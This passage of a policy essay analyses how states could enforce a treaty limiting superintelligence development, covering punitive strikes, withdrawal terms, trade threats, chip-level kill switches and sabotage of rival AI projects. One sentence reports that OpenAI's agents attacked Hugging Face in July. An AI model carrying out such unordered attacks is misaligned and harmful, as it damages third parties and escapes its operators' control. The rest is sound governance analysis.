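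The powers can respond to a breach without a prior vote. The council reviews each action afterwards, so a veto can delay inspections but cannot stop the response. Any breach could count as "flagrant" in the terms of the Locarno treaty, and each power judges for itself. This makes a response more likely, but it also makes a mistake more likely to end in an attack.

Parts of Article XII would limit the damage. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It must stop once the violator has surrendered or destroyed the hardware, and it may not seize territory or topple a government. The violator can therefore end the attack by taking a definite step, whereas Iran has no such way to end the restored UN sanctions.

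Parties also promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but that promise would probably fail Selten's test. If another state bombed its data centre, a government would face enormous pressure to hit back, and it could always claim that the evidence was poor or the attack excessive. The council could settle the dispute only if the attacker and the victim, who could well be its two members, both agreed.

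The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. Parties might argue that they had consented in advance, but a state that never signed has not consented, and the Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm's sabotage of Iranian centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. All three targeted states without nuclear weapons. Iran has also kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the 2025 strikes. Bombing a Chinese or American data centre would carry a far higher risk of war. That risk makes c enormous in the earlier calculation of whether a responder will act, so a government would bomb one only if it expected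 superintelligence to be about equally terrible.

### A year's notice or four months

A party may leave under Article XV if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same formula as in older arms-control treaties. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, while the other parties verify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. A state that has left remains subject to Protective Actions.

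Withdrawal would therefore end a state's membership in the agreement but change little else. Scher and colleagues accept that this goes beyond what they found in earlier treaties, but argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, whether or not its builder was a party to the agreement. They point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still came under UN sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under powers that every UN member has accepted. A state that attacked another under a treaty the target had left would have no such authority.

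A government that wants to leave the agreement to build superintelligence will not spend its last year as a party destroying the chips it needs. It will either refuse to hand them over, which at least gives the other parties a clear warning, or cheat without giving notice. The draft makes lawful exit so unattractive that secret defection becomes more appealing by comparison.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) supposes that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit training and that none of them can switch off another's chips. Their main reason to comply would then be to protect their reputations. Finke presents this as the pessimistic case and recommends a notice period of only four months.

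The two notice periods are so different because Scher and colleagues want to protect the states left behind when a member leaves, while Finke wants to protect the members when a state outside the agreement catches up. In Finke's scenario, such a state obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might hold the members back until the outsider had overtaken them. Four months' notice would be short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

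Finke also thinks states are more likely to violate an agreement that they cannot leave. This is a good objection to Article XV. But four months' notice protects the remaining parties much less if the departing state already has data centres, as the United States and China do. Either country could prepare during the notice period and start a banned training run on the day it ended.

Reputation would be a weak restraint against a prize this large. Suppose that a state that cheats and fails keeps nearly all the benefits of cooperation and loses only some goodwill, so that D = 55. The limit is then 5/45, so an 11% chance of a decisive lead would be enough to justify cheating. Finke adds that reputation is more valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with others, which is uncertain. A harsher response to cheating would have to cut off some of that trade.

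### Throttling trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to bring about a mutual slowdown.

Their first point fits the formula. If China valued a deal that froze it behind the United States at only 40, its limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. They recommend a threat to get China to sign, but the same threat could also hold China to the agreement afterwards by lowering D.

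It is less clear that an American government would carry out the threat. In 2025 Trump backed down from a trade war after massive and effective Chinese retaliation, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that his administration then held back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. China controls exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* that the American AI boom also relies on many Chinese data-centre components. Throttling could therefore slow the responder's own AI companies as well as the defector's.

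The events of November are more encouraging for Salib and Goldstein. Three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips abroad. China threatened countermeasures but still received Trump warmly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said it was very important for China to stop a spiral of further controls. So far, it appears that limited steps can hurt China without ending the truce.

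A penalty deters only if compliance would avoid it. The United States already restricts sales of its best chips, and it has kept those restrictions out of its AI talks with China. Beijing has no reason to expect that limiting its AI development would get them lifted, or that refusing would cause them to be tightened. American sanctions similarly weakened the European snapback against Iran. China is also ordering few of the chips it may still buy, as it builds its own, so the threat of restricting chip sales may weaken each year.

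### Limits built into the chips

Onni Aarne and James Petrie, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), sought a response to defection that would require less courage from governments. Their guarantees come from a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside a casing designed to resist tampering. The processor could check what the chip was computing and stop it if necessary. Updates could change the processor's rules if they carried the digital signatures of whoever the agreement authorised.

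They compare two ways to use it.

| | Verification-based agreement | Rule-based agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **What the chip does** | Proves to the other parties what it has been used for | Refuses computations that break the shared rules |
| **Who responds to a breach** | Governments | The chip |
| **How a state could break out** | Openly ignore the limit and hope that the others do little | Defeat the hardware or get chips without it |
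| **Main danger** | A slow or divided response | Abuse by those who control the rules |

A verification-based limit solves the problem of detection but leaves open Iklé's question of how to respond once a violation is detected. A rule-based limit comes closer to resolving that question because nobody has to decide to respond. It would lower p by forcing a defector to replace its hardware before it could begin. Aarne and Petrie's game-theoretic analysis suggests that an agreement covering all relevant chips could be stable, given reasonable assumptions about what states want and the risk of catastrophe. The table of risks above shows how much depends on the assumption about catastrophe.

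Governments would give up more under a rule-based limit. A country whose hospitals, banks and army ran on such chips would depend on foreign signatures for the rules governing those chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in chips made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued the following month that built-in kill switches would help hackers.

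Scher and colleagues doubt the technology is ready. They think owners could evade remote checks if nobody knew where the chips were, perhaps just by not installing an update, and they want inspectors on site at first. Older chips without the processor would also need monitoring until they wore out. They nevertheless suggest mutual kill switches for parties that fear the other side will withdraw. The United States and China could each use these to permanently shut down the other's large groups of chips.

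A mutual kill switch is appealing as an automatic threat, but a state that secretly disabled the switch in its own chips could turn off its rival's chips and race alone. Unless both sides were sure that their switches would survive a surprise attack, each might be tempted to strike first.

### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the case for sabotaging rival AI projects. It predicts that states will see a rival's bid for superintelligence as a threat to their survival, because the rival might either dominate them or lose control of what it built. AI projects are also easy to damage. Other states could spy on them, corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, at worst, bomb the data centre, so no state could count on finishing its bid.

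They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and argue that it largely exists already. It needs no treaty, but they want to make it more stable by having states agree on which acts would bring which responses, place data centres away from cities and open projects to some inspection. Article XII would put much the same threat into a treaty, with rules about when to stop.

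Critics have mostly attacked the nuclear analogy. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states see little of one another's AI progress, that sabotage might only delay a project, and that nobody knows which step should trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual, so a rival can advance in small steps without ever appearing to make a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives are worse.

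The critics are right about the trigger, but their point about delay is weaker than it looks. Sabotage that delays a project by 12 months also gives others 12 more months to find it and respond. In the earlier example, moving the defector's window from 6–30 months to 18–42 months would reduce p from 0.5 to zero for a response that takes 18 months. But the saboteur would have to keep the defector from using those extra months to hide its project better.

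A threat of sabotage can also weaken the agreement it protects. A government that expects attacks on its data centres will want to bury or disperse them and keep their locations secret, but inspectors need to know those locations. A state that listed every large group of chips, as Scher and colleagues would require, would also give its rivals a list of targets.

### How far the comparison with arms control holds

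Detecting a very large training run should be possible because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and a great deal of electricity. But chip tracking has been poor in practice. American authorities accuse a Singaporean firm of helping to divert restricted Nvidia chips to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), and Chinese companies have rented computing power in third countries. Research is even harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of, but they concede that a new approach might need only a handful of people and ordinary computers.

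Breakout time was a usable idea for Iran because physicists know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, so negotiators could argue about whether a year's warning was sufficient. Nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, or whether more training would be enough, so negotiators of an AI agreement would first have to argue about whether a defector needed a month or a decade. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues leaves chips in existence, which they say may make breakout time too short. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need ten years or more to rebuild them, but the world would also lose the AI it now uses.

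Restoring the position before a violation is harder with AI than in any of the earlier cases. A navy can scrap a battleship and a government can ship its uranium abroad, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy before the inspectors come. Destroying the defector's whole data centre would not restore the earlier situation if a copy was running elsewhere. Scher and colleagues warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, and their draft is designed mainly to prevent training. A response that arrives after training ends may therefore be too late, even if nobody has yet gained a decisive lead.

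It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. A company might break a limit without its government's knowledge, or a model might do damage that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. A victim in another country might think such an attack was deliberate. The incident channel could be very useful here, because a prompt admission works like the contrition in Wu and Axelrod's tournament. But a deliberate attacker could also use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident, unless the governments agree on what evidence should accompany an alert. Conversely, sabotage can be mistaken for an accident, because a training run may fail due to a foreign agency's interference or an ordinary bug.

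The biggest difference from the earlier cases may be that the responding state is itself tempted to race. France did not want the Rhineland for itself in 1936, but a government that catches a rival cheating on an AI limit may see an excuse to drop a limit it never liked. Bessent calls American AI companies "our shield" and says they must keep their lead (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang*, 2026). Trump told reporters after the Shenzhen meeting that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

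A government that sees little danger in superintelligence can credibly threaten to race, but its other threats are less credible. In the illustrative table, the threat to race deters least when the rival sees little danger in the technology. A government that greatly fears superintelligence may be willing to risk sabotage, but its threat to race is not credible because it expects the race to end in disaster. The best response to a defection therefore depends partly on what the responding government believes about AI, which could change at the next election.

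### Slowing down without an agreement

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want the United States to adopt its own AI rules before there is an international agreement. How much time those rules could add depends on the American lead over China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause could last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and Finke uses about seven months. A slowdown within that margin would require no inspectors in China and no plan for a Chinese defection, because China would have made no commitments.

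Whether slowing down is worth the risk depends on how much safer the extra time makes superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has a 90% chance of building superintelligence first and a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does. If slowing down reduces its chance of coming first to 75%, the risk of catastrophe must fall to 16% or less to compensate, since 0.9 × 0.7 and 0.75 × 0.84 both equal 0.63. This calculation assumes that a Chinese victory is worth nothing to the United States. An American who was less afraid of that outcome would accept a smaller gain in safety.

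The Trump administration mostly rejects the idea. Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Bessent argues that leading American models are the best protection against attacks by Chinese ones, which implies that every lost month leaves the country less safe. He has a point about cyberattacks, since defenders can use the better model to find weaknesses first, but his argument does not address the worry that the better model is itself hard to control.

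Scher and colleagues reject a lone pause for a different reason. They argue that six months would not be nearly enough to solve the technical problems, and they want a halt that could last decades. Amodei would widen the lead over China by selling it fewer advanced chips and stopping its companies from copying American models. That would allow a longer slowdown, but it would also make China less likely to join one if Salib and Goldstein are right that China will not accept permanent second place.
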